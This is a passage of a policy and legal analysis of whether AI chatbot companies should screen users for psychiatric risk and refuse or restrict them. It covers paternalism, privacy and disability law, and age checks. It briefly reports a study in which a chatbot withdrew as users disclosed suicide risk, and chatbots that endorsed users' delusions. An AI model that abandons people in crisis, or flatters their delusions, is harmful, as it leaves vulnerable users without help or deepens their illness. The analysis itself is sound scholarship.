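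DISCOVER's participants also lost nothing by scoring high. They had joined a study about stress and well-being, and most already suspected depression. Someone who wants help planning a holiday might be much more upset to learn that a company considers them too ill to use its product. In other studies of online screening, some people said their results shocked or discouraged them. A person who already feels like a burden to others could read a refusal as confirmation. Accurate flags carry this risk as much as mistaken ones, and perhaps more, because rejection tends to hurt depressed people more.

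Just asking about suicide seems to be safer. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* cites a study in which such questions did not harm patients' self-worth, and reports that both patients and staff wanted more routine screening. But a patient upset by the questions can talk to the doctor who asked them. People in DISCOVER were alone with a website, and some said the questions themselves had brought up bad feelings.

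### Whether a company may refuse people for their own good

The argument for refusing flagged users access begins with the company's duty of care. If a company invites people to confide in its product at any hour and estimates how many of them show signs of suicidal planning, it can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Ignoring a questionnaire result that identifies a particular person as at risk looks worse than not screening that person at all.

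Opponents can accept this duty but deny that refusal fulfills it. A person who is turned away is still in crisis, but the company is no longer involved. *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a paper from the research organization Sentio, similarly argues that withdrawal "is also a failure", though it tested only one model and a few of the possible orders in which a user might reveal risk factors. Supporters can reply that refusal should come with a referral, much as a hospital without the right ward transfers a patient. In a transfer, however, somebody at the other hospital is expecting the patient. The comparison is reasonable if a company has a counselor ready to talk to each person it refuses, but not if it only shows them a phone number.

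Impaired judgment is a stronger reason to interfere. Far more philosophers accept stopping people who may not be able to judge a risk (soft paternalism) than overruling people who can (hard paternalism). The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that people who become psychotic cannot handle everyday reality, and that a chatbot might intensify their hallucinations or delusions. He would restrict the use of AI as a mental health tool for people with psychotic disorders and those for whom suicide is a possible outcome. DuBois replies that it is a fallacy to assume that everyone with a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder has persistently poor judgment. Most have long stretches of ordinary competence between periods of illness.

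Both could be right, which creates a problem for screening at sign-up. Soft paternalism justifies restricting a woman while she is manic, when she is least likely to report that anything is wrong. Between episodes she would truthfully report her history, and the company would then restrict her while her judgment was sound. Kleinman would rely on clinical guidelines, professional standards and licensing boards, not a company questionnaire, and he thinks mental health professionals should always be the ones to identify a crisis.

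Adults are also free to do many things that endanger them, such as climbing mountains and drinking heavily, and depression doesn't take away that freedom. Supporters of refusal can answer that some of the danger falls on others. Kleinman mentions violence associated with psychosis, and one case Frances and Ramos collected involved a man who attacked his mother. A real threat to another person would justify stepping in, even against the wishes of the person making it. But a threat is something a particular person does or says, so a diagnosis alone doesn't count as one.

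Refusing people because of a diagnosis also treats them unequally. A bartender may refuse to serve someone who is drunk, but not everyone who has ever been treated for alcoholism. Supporters can reply that doctors constantly treat people differently based on diagnosis, and that fairness only requires treating equal risks equally. That defense works only if the diagnosis predicts risk well, but asking about past psychosis would have missed most of the patients harmed at Vanderbilt.

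The last objection is that screening puts the burden of a defective product on its users. If a chatbot endorses delusions, the company should fix it before turning away people who might have them. A commenter on the Techdirt article wrote that a physical object that sometimes convinced people to kill themselves would be "off the shelves in a heartbeat", however useful others found it. Supporters of screening can answer that some good products are dangerous to a minority. Penicillin can kill someone who is allergic to it, and nobody concludes that the manufacturer should withdraw it. Calling chatbots "contraindicated" for suicidal patients rests on the same idea. But penicillin can't be made harmless to people with the allergy, while companies have already made newer chatbots much less likely to reinforce delusions. A patient with the allergy also gets a different antibiotic, whereas a refused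 user may get nothing.

The psychiatrist Daniel Barron takes a position between Kleinman's and DuBois's. He thinks a sweeping ban is clumsier than judging each task by how much damage a failure would do to a given group. He would let AI schedule appointments for almost anyone, but would want heavy human supervision if it diagnosed people with a serious mental illness. The law professor Hank Greely thinks nobody yet knows enough to answer the question and would focus on setting up ways to find out. Barron's approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because people can use the same window to schedule an appointment and to discuss whether life is worth living.

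### Whether companion chatbots are different

Some objections to refusal are weaker for companion chatbots. Few people need one for work or study, so a refused user keeps their other tools. The relationship is the product, so the company can't easily separate harmless uses from those that might do damage. Barron also cites research suggesting that AI could worsen isolation in people with serious mental illness because it cannot offer genuine emotional support.

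Companion chatbots also provide the best argument for screening users before the first conversation. Someone locked out after six months may feel that they have lost a partner, so if a company is going to refuse a person, it is kinder to do so before they become attached.

Other objections to screening are stronger for companion apps. Isolated and depressed people have the most to gain from companionship, and they include Replika users who credited the app with keeping them alive. The app's developer also designed the features that create attachment, so it has less excuse for treating the user's vulnerability as the problem.

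The case for refusing access is therefore strongest for someone who is currently psychotic or manic and wants to begin an intense relationship with a chatbot that agrees with everything. It is much weaker for someone with a history of depression who wants a companion in the evenings, and weakest for someone with the same history who wants help with a spreadsheet. A platform cannot distinguish these three people if its sign-up form covers only depression.

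## Privacy and disability discrimination

A company could try to tell those three people apart by adding questions about past psychosis, mania and medication. But each question would add to the medical information the company holds, most of it about people who are well. Privacy laws limit what the company may do with that information, and discrimination laws limit when it may turn someone away because of a disability.

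### The records each approach creates

A completed PHQ-9 is a health record linked to an account. It consists of nine numbers, a total and a date, so anyone who obtains it can understand it at a glance. In-conversation detection uses text the company already has and adds an inference, such as that a message probably expresses suicidal thoughts. People who fill in a form know what they have told the company, but users may never learn that the system has made a wrong inference about them, for example by labeling a crime novelist suicidal.

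A detector that scans conversations for psychiatric risk processes far more personal information than a nine-question screening form, because it covers everything users write. That includes what they say about a spouse's drinking or a friend's breakdown, even though the spouse and friend never consented to it.

| | Questionnaire answers | Inferences from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users see the questions, but may lose access if they decline to answer | Users may accept the terms of service without realizing that software looks for signs of illness |
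| Retention | At least the result, for as long as it affects access | Seconds for a helpline banner; longer if the system compares conversations |
| Breach | A thief gets a ready-made list of people with symptoms | A thief gets private conversations, with labels showing which are the most sensitive |
| Court orders | A short record that lawyers can easily use | Transcripts that contain more but take longer to search |
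| Advertising | The company could target people by score | The company could target people by label, which users would find hard to notice |

Mental health records have been breached before. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded money from individual patients and published some of their therapy notes. Companies also can't always keep promises to delete data. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence, and the order applied for several months. A court could also order a company to preserve screening scores, so it is safest not to create them. A detector can discard its label after showing a banner, but a company that refuses people based on a score has to keep a record of whom it refused.

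### The BetterHelp case

BetterHelp, an online service that matches people with licensed therapists, already requires new customers to answer questions about their mental health. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of using some of the answers for advertising.

According to the complaint, visitors had to complete an intake questionnaire before creating an account. It covered depression, medication, problems with intimacy and previous therapy. One question was about thoughts of being better off dead or hurting oneself, and was nearly the same as the last question on the PHQ-9. A banner described the answers as "general and anonymous" background information, and a message beside the medication question promised that they would stay private between the visitor and the counselor.

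The FTC alleged that BetterHelp broke such promises from 2013 to December 2020, mainly to find new customers and bring back people who had visited without paying:

- It uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018. Facebook matched more than 4 million of them to its own users. BetterHelp had scrambled the addresses, but knew that Facebook could still match them.
- It told Facebook that more than 1.5 million people had answered yes to the question about previous therapy. The signal had the code name "AddToWishlist", but a junior marketing analyst had explained its meaning to a Facebook employee.
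- It gave Snapchat the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors, gave the advertising company Criteo more than 70,000 email addresses, and also sent addresses to Pinterest.
- It used the answers of about 600,000 people on its service for LGBTQ clients, who had said that their identity contributed to their mental health concerns, to find similar people to advertise to on Facebook.

The FTC's complaint against BetterHelp gives examples of answers the company shared, which concern previous therapy and finances, not suicidal thoughts. But the FTC treated even email addresses as health information, because BetterHelp had collected them only from people seeking therapy. By the same reasoning, a list of users who had failed a chatbot's psychiatric screen would be health information even if it contained none of their answers.

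The FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) explains that BetterHelp had also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, though no government agency or other outside body had verified that it did. One of the complaint's eight counts alleged that using health data without people's clear consent was unfair, whatever the company had promised.

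BetterHelp settled the case for $7.8 million, about 1% of its 2021 revenue. The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, bans the company from sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp must also ask the recipients to delete the data, follow a data retention schedule, and undergo outside privacy assessments for 20 years. Customers received refunds in two rounds. According to the FTC, the second sent more than $2.6 million to over 534,000 people, or about $5 each.

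No court tested the allegations, and BetterHelp neither admitted nor denied them. It said publicly that it had used limited, encrypted information and that large health providers routinely do the same. If that is true, it is a reason to worry that a chatbot company would use answers to its screening questionnaire this way. BetterHelp needed the answers to choose a therapist for each customer, but a chatbot company would also collect them from people who only wanted help with an unrelated task, such as a spreadsheet.

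### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and companies that handle medical data on their behalf. It protects a PHQ-9 score in a doctor's files but usually not the same score in a chatbot account. Privacy experts told CyberScoop that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly fall outside the law's main category of covered organizations. HIPAA doesn't apply even to ChatGPT Health, which connects to users' medical records, according to JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*. HIPAA would cover a company that screened patients on behalf of a hospital, because the company would be handling the hospital's data.

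The FTC used general consumer protection law against BetterHelp over its sharing of users' health data for advertising. An article reproduced in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI faces no federal constraint like the one that stops a hospital from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. But HIPAA sets detailed rules in advance, while the FTC acted more than two years after BetterHelp had stopped most of the sharing.

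### Washington's health data law

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to close this gap. Under the act, a company may collect health data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person requested. The company needs separate consent to share the data, unless sharing is necessary for that product or service, and a signed authorization to sell them. The act's definition of a consumer excludes people who use a chatbot for their employer.

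A chatbot can answer questions without a PHQ-9 score, so a company would struggle to show that the questionnaire is necessary to provide the service. It could argue that safety is part of the service, but consent would be the more obvious legal basis. Consent must be freely given, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. It's unclear whether users consent freely if they must answer the questionnaire to use the chatbot.

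The law also gives people the right to have their health data deleted, including from backups. A user denied access because of their PHQ-9 score could demand that the company delete the score, then apply again. The law has exceptions for responding to fraud, security incidents and illegal activity, but not for preventing users from harming themselves.

Detection falls under the same rules, because the act covers health information that a company infers from other data. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy* gives the example of a retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant. A label marking a user as suicidal would surely be covered too. But a company can argue much more convincingly that it needs detection than that it needs a questionnaire, because Washington's companion chatbot law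 will require detection of suicidal thoughts from January 2027.

Both the state and private individuals can enforce Washington's My Health My Data Act. The first private suit, filed in February 2025, was against Amazon, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). No court appears to have applied the act to psychiatric screening by a chatbot company.

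### European privacy law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. Most of the exceptions would not help a chatbot company. The one for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is rarely true of someone using a chatbot. The one for medical diagnosis requires a professional bound by secrecy, and the one for substantial public interest requires a basis in law. That leaves explicit consent, which must be freely given. Making a service conditional on data it does not need weighs heavily against treating the consent as free.

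Detection has its own consent problem, because users can't explicitly agree to something they haven't noticed. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "health data" broadly, and held in 2024 that it includes what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if no prescription is required. An inference that a user is manic reveals more than such an order does. A national law requiring detection could provide the missing legal basis if it included suitable safeguards.

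Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly. If the decision uses health data, the company needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, according to the text reproduced in ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*. If the company relies on consent, the person can also demand human involvement and contest the result. If 5% of the 20.6 million users flagged in the earlier example did so, employees would have about a million cases to review.

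Refusal at sign-up might not be significant enough to trigger Article 22. It probably isn't for someone who wants recipes, but it might be for someone who needs the chatbot for work or relies on it because of a disability. No court appears to have decided this for a chatbot. The UK's amended version of the rule also restricts fully automated decisions based on health data.

The EU is revising the GDPR. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop proposed changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

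### Disability discrimination in the United States

Even if every user consented to the questionnaire, refusing people access because of their scores could be discrimination. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled people. But it applies to a "place of public accommodation", and Congress wrote it in 1990 with hotels, shops and theaters in mind.

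Courts disagree about whether an online service can be a "place of public accommodation" under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). In 2012, a federal court in Massachusetts let a lawsuit over missing captions on Netflix proceed, even though people watched its films at home. In 2015, a federal appeals court in California ruled that the ADA did not cover Netflix because its service had no connection to a physical place. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where the narrower view applies. No court appears to have ruled on whether the ADA covers a chatbot. California's civil rights law applies to "all business establishments", so a user refused access there might rely on it instead.

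If the ADA does apply, a refused user would have to show that they have a disability, meaning an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Under federal regulations, major depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia will almost always qualify. The ADA also protects people whom a business wrongly treats as having an impairment, unless that impairment is minor and brief. Some users flagged by mistake could therefore sue too.

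The user would then challenge the test itself. The federal rule, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, forbids eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people unless the business shows that they are necessary. A PHQ-9 threshold of 10 would turn away about 85% of depressed applicants who answered honestly but only 15% of those without depression, so it tends to screen out people with depression. The company would have to show that it can't provide its chatbot without the threshold, even though every major competitor operates without one.

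The company's best defense would be safety. The rule allows legitimate safety requirements if they are based on actual risks, not on speculation, stereotypes or generalizations about disabled people. The Justice Department's commentary, which Corada reproduces, gives the examples of a minimum height for amusement park rides and a swimming requirement for rafting trips. Both protect the customer, so the company could fairly argue that safety requirements can protect customers themselves as well as other people.

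A rafting company tests whether people can swim because those who can't may drown if they fall in. Nobody has established a comparable link between a PHQ-9 score and harm from a chatbot, so a threshold based on that score looks much more like a generalization about depressed people. Better research could establish such a link.

The ADA also lets a business exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", but under Title III the threat must be to the health or safety of others, so a user's risk of suicide wouldn't qualify. Employers, by contrast, may refuse someone a job that would endanger that person's own health, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002. Before excluding a customer who may endanger others, a business must assess that individual using current medical knowledge or other objective evidence and consider whether reasonable changes would reduce the risk, and an automatic cutoff involves neither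 step.

### The UK's proportionality test

The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers anyone who provides a service to the public, with or without physical premises. It defines disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities, generally one lasting at least 12 months. The PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks, so many people with high scores wouldn't qualify as disabled.

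For those who do, the act forbids unfavorable treatment because of something that arises from the disability, such as symptoms that lead to a high score. The business has a defense if its treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", or if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. A company that screens its users would find the second defense much harder to use, because it would have looked for signs of illness.

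To judge proportionality, a court considers whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a less restrictive one would work, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the person. Preventing suicide is clearly a legitimate aim. The company would have more trouble meeting the other criteria, because no trial shows that refusing people a chatbot protects them, and the company could offer a helpline or a safer chatbot instead. The act doesn't allow this defense for direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favorably because of the disability itself. Refusing everyone with a diagnosis of schizophrenia would come close to direct discrimination.

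### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that used high depression scores to find users who would pay most to avoid being alone would be an obvious target. Giving the same users a less flattering chatbot to protect them would not be exploitation.

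The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't require companies to give users a psychiatric questionnaire. A supporter of screening might argue that a company has to know who is vulnerable to avoid exploiting them, but it can also comply by making sure that its chatbot exploits nobody. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide how the ban applies to chatbots that encourage dependence.

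The act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't apply to typed conversations. They cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude the content of written text but include the way a person types. A classifier that detects signs of despair in typed messages is therefore probably outside the rules, while one that detects despair in a user's voice is probably covered. The company would have to tell users about the voice classifier, and employers and schools generally may not use one except for medical or safety reasons.

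### Refusing flagged users or changing their chatbot

Suppose one company refuses everyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and another admits them but gives them a chatbot with less flattery, no romantic role-play and a daily time limit.

| Legal issue | Refusal above the threshold | Changed chatbot for flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | Needs a legal basis for the questionnaire and for storing the result | The same, even if the flag comes from conversations |
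| Automated decisions under the GDPR | May count as a significant effect | Less likely to count, unless the limits are severe |
| ADA, if it applies | The company must show that exclusion is necessary or that the risk is real | Still unequal treatment, but users keep most of the service |
| UK proportionality | Weak, because milder measures are available | Stronger, because it is one of those milder measures |
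| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply if the changes really protect users |

Changing the chatbot for flagged users is much easier to defend than denying them access, mainly because someone flagged by mistake can still use it for work, study and disability support. But it may still be unlawful. The ADA rule protects "fully and equally enjoying" a service, and flagged users who pay full price for fewer hours aren't enjoying it equally. The company would have to justify each limit separately. It could probably justify less flattery for someone who is becoming delusional, but it would have trouble justifying a one-hour limit on a spreadsheet assistant for someone with mild depression.

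Both designs raise the privacy problem because they depend on knowing or guessing who is ill. The company could better defend itself against a discrimination claim by letting flagged users switch back to the ordinary chatbot, because the ADA generally lets disabled people decline special arrangements made for them. But users in a manic episode might be especially likely to switch back.

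## What age checks show about restricting access

OpenAI already moves ChatGPT users it estimates are under 18 to a restricted version, whether or not they want it. Age is the only personal trait chatbot companies use to restrict access on a large scale. Age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) therefore provides the best available evidence of what happens when a company classifies all its users, including many who would rather not be classified.

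### Four ways to establish age

Asking users for their date of birth costs the company nothing, but it blocks only underage users who tell the truth, since any 13-year-old can work out which year to enter. A questionnaire about symptoms has the same weakness, though lying about a date of birth takes even less skill.

Documents are much more reliable. A passport shows how old its owner is, and a live selfie can confirm that the owner is the person holding the phone. But some adults have no suitable document, others don't want to show one, and a contractor may keep copies of the documents people submit.

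Facial age estimation needs no document. The user takes a selfie, and software trained on faces of known age estimates their age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such programs on large sets of photographs, and reported that the best one in 2014 was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported that in NIST's 2024 child safety test, which focused on ages 13 to 16, the average error ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years across six companies' programs.

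NIST also runs a test modeled on shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. An age-estimation program makes a false positive when it judges an underage person to be 25 or older. On one set of photographs in 2024, the false positive rate ranged from about 5% to 35%. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The seven-year margin helps keep that rate low, but it also means that many people aged 18 to 24 have to show a document.

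Australia commissioned its own trial before it barred children under 16 from having social media accounts. The trial covered more than 60 technologies, and the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* called age assurance "practical and achievable". Results for estimating age from faces were more mixed. The best programs were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). An error of that size matters a great deal for someone close to the age limit, though not for a 40-year-old. The table shows how often seven providers' programs let people through when the limit was 13.

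| True age | Let through | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | Refuse |
| 11 | 47% | Refuse |
| 12 | 63% | Refuse |
| 13 | 76% | Admit |
| 14 | 90% | Admit |
| 15 | 94% | Admit |
| 16 | 99% | Admit |

Age checks admitted nearly two-thirds of 12-year-olds and refused nearly a quarter of 13-year-olds. With a limit of 16, the age-check programs wrongly refused 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds.

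The Age Check Certification Scheme recommends a buffer around the age limit and considers it a misunderstanding to expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age. A service for adults might rely on estimation only for the clear cases, admitting people who seem to be 21 or older and refusing those who seem to be under 15, and send everyone in between for another check, such as an identity document.

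Age checks may also make more errors for some groups than for others. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analyzed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or southeast Asian background. The trial's final report, however, found no significant evidence of systematic differences between skin tones.

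Age inference means working out a user's age from facts other than their face or date of birth. The company finds such a fact, confirms that it belongs to this user, and works out what it implies. Someone on the Australian electoral roll is probably at least 18, and a pupil in Year 9 is probably between 13 and 15. The conclusion is less certain when the evidence is weaker. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) lists slang typical of preteens as an example, but gives the resulting guess low confidence.

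The trial has no measured error rates for age inference, because the assessors relied on interviews and the providers' own documents. They also warned that inference can turn into continuous monitoring and profiling when a platform applies it to a whole account. OpenAI uses this account-wide form, which is the one most like a detector of psychiatric risk.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model combines: how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page adds the general topics they talk about. The prediction can override a declared date of birth, and OpenAI applies the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age.

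The restricted version, called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026, limits graphic violence and romantic or violent role-play, among other things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Microsoft researchers want companies to measure similar behaviors for users of every age.

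If OpenAI's age-prediction model misclassifies an adult as a teenager, the adult keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. They submit a selfie or identity document to Persona, the outside company that also handles OpenAI's mandatory checks. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

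TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who objected to giving up more personal details to correct OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI had acknowledged "a privacy compromise for adults" when it announced its plans, but it considered the tradeoff worthwhile, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

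OpenAI's announcements don't include error rates for its age checks. The best available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would give about 12 million young people adult settings. There is no corresponding figure for adults classified as minors, so nobody outside the company can say how many people have had to appeal.

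An independent test suggests that the system can miss obvious cases. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The system moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. But a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and adults pretending to be children may not otherwise behave like them.

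A company can fail to act on relevant information even when it already appears in a conversation. The chatbot acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but this had no effect on the account's settings. Similarly, the mental health chatbot Ash had a classifier that missed a private code the chatbot itself could read.

### Character.AI and the rules for companion chatbots

Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, rather than offer them a restricted version. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. To decide who was under 18, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside services, including Persona.

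Character.AI's age restriction is the nearest real example of a company refusing its central feature to a group it considers vulnerable. The company gave people about four weeks' notice, which softened the break for those attached to a character. Nobody appears to have measured whether they felt better afterward, or how many moved to another companion app. Those outcomes would matter most to anyone proposing the same restriction for adults at psychiatric risk.

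Several governments have written age rules for companion chatbots. Industry codes in force in Australia since March 2026 require companies to protect children from chatbots that produce sexual material or content promoting self-harm, with age checks where the risk is high. California requires operators to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, but only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. A company that never checks ages may know of very few minors among its users. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would make companies verify every user's age, so they could no longer claim not to know, and would bar minors from AI companions. China's rules make users of companion services give their age at registration. All of these measures sort people by age and not by mental health.

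### What followed the laws in the UK and Australia

Since July 25, 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required strong age checks on pornography sites and on services that carry material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, reported that visits to pornography sites fell by about a third over the next three months. But some of the visitors missing from the British statistics were still using the sites through VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The number of people using VPN apps each day rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Many were probably adults who didn't want to show their face or passport to a pornography site.

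Other users went to sites that ignored the law. In August 2025 the Washington Post looked at the UK's 90 most popular pornography sites and found that 14 had no age checks. Those 14 had gained visitors, while traffic to the sites with checks had fallen sharply.

Age checks also created new records that could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the documents, which users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age, to review those appeals.

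Australia's social media law took effect on December 10, 2025, and requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They had removed over 310,000 more by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

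In a survey of children and parents, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with a social media account fell from 52.4% before the law to 42.1% three months later, a drop of only about one fifth. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had an account before the law either kept it or made a new one. These findings are compatible with the companies' counts of restricted accounts, because one child may have several accounts and can replace a lost one in minutes. A company's count of restricted accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many people it has kept out.

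Poor enforcement explains part of this. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. According to FBC News, the eSafety commissioner said one platform had allowed an average of 24 face scans a day before it changed its practice. If a scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, 24 attempts give a 92% chance of getting through. In practice the errors would be related because the face is the same, but a child can change the lighting, angle or expression.

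By March, eSafety (2026) was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It published the survey while those investigations were still under way. Enforcement had barely begun, and three months is early to judge a law. Companies have since tightened their checks.

The survey also found benefits. The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, perhaps because fewer of their friends were on it. Restricting a whole age group can change what is normal in that group, but restricting scattered adults based on their psychiatric risk could not, because their friends and colleagues would still use the chatbot.

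The survey also found that parents had become less aware of what some children did on social media, especially girls and 10-to-12-year-olds. This doesn't establish that the law caused the change, but children who break a rule have a reason to hide it. An adult who got around a psychiatric screen might also be slower to tell a partner or therapist how much they were using a chatbot.

### Where psychiatric risk differs from age

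Age checks have had these problems even though age is one of the easiest traits to check. Every person has one true age, and most adults have a document that shows it. A company can use that document to correct mistakes made by facial estimation or behavioral inference, so it can tolerate a fairly inaccurate first check.

No document shows that someone is safe to use a chatbot. Dong and Wang would let users submit a medical report, but a report can only record a diagnosis or describe how the person was on the day of the examination. Someone wrongly flagged as suicidal can't use one to prove they are not, and many people have no psychiatrist to ask. The nearest equivalent to checking a passport for age is an interview with a clinician, which takes far longer than an age check by selfie, and its result may be valid for only a few weeks.

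A psychiatric detector is harder to build and test than an age detector because no document can confirm a user's psychiatric risk the way an ID confirms age. OpenAI can compare its age predictions with the ages of users who have verified theirs, and correct the model where it is wrong. To do the same for psychosis or suicidal thoughts, it would need clinicians to assess a large number of users, and clinicians often disagree about borderline cases. A company could therefore use a poor psychiatric detector for years without learning how often it was wrong.

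Age also changes on a known schedule. An adult never becomes a minor again, so OpenAI can stop predicting the age of anyone who passes one check. A user who was well at sign-up, however, can become manic within days, and a suicidal crisis may pass just as fast. Psychiatric clearance would therefore never be final, and a person who successfully appealed one flag could be flagged again the following month and have to repeat the whole process.

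Severe psychiatric risk is rarer than being under 18, so a screen for it with the same error rates as an age check would have a larger share of wrong flags. Suppose that 100 million of a billion users are under 18, and that an age check catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. (The 5% is invented.) It would flag 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. For a condition that affects 0.15% of users, the same error rates would make fewer than 3% of the flags right.

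Supporters of screening can reasonably reply that age is only a rough guide to risk too. A steady 17-year-old may be in less danger from a companion chatbot than a lonely 25-year-old, yet few people object to treating them differently. A cutoff at age 18 is no less arbitrary than a cutoff at 10 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. If society accepts a crude age limit to protect people, it could also accept a crude screening cutoff.

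An elected legislature usually sets the age limit, everyone knows what it is, and everyone who lives long enough reaches it. If the limit is 18, a 17-year-old loses access for a year at most. A company that excluded people who score 10 or higher on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, would be choosing its own cutoff on a scale designed for other purposes, and it might exclude a person with recurring depression for much of their life. Adults also normally have the right to make their own decisions, while the law already limits what children may decide for themselves. Age limits therefore show that a test need not be perfect to be acceptable, but they don't justify an equally crude limit for adults with psychiatric symptoms.

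### Where the comparison holds

Inferring age from behavior is technically very similar to inferring distress. In both cases a company combines weak signals from an account, chooses a threshold and accepts some errors. Some of the signals overlap, since activity at three in the morning might suggest a teenager on vacation, a night-shift worker or a person in a manic episode. OpenAI has shown that a company can run an age-inference system across a consumer chatbot, but not that the system is accurate, and the test by Common Sense Media is a reason not to assume so.

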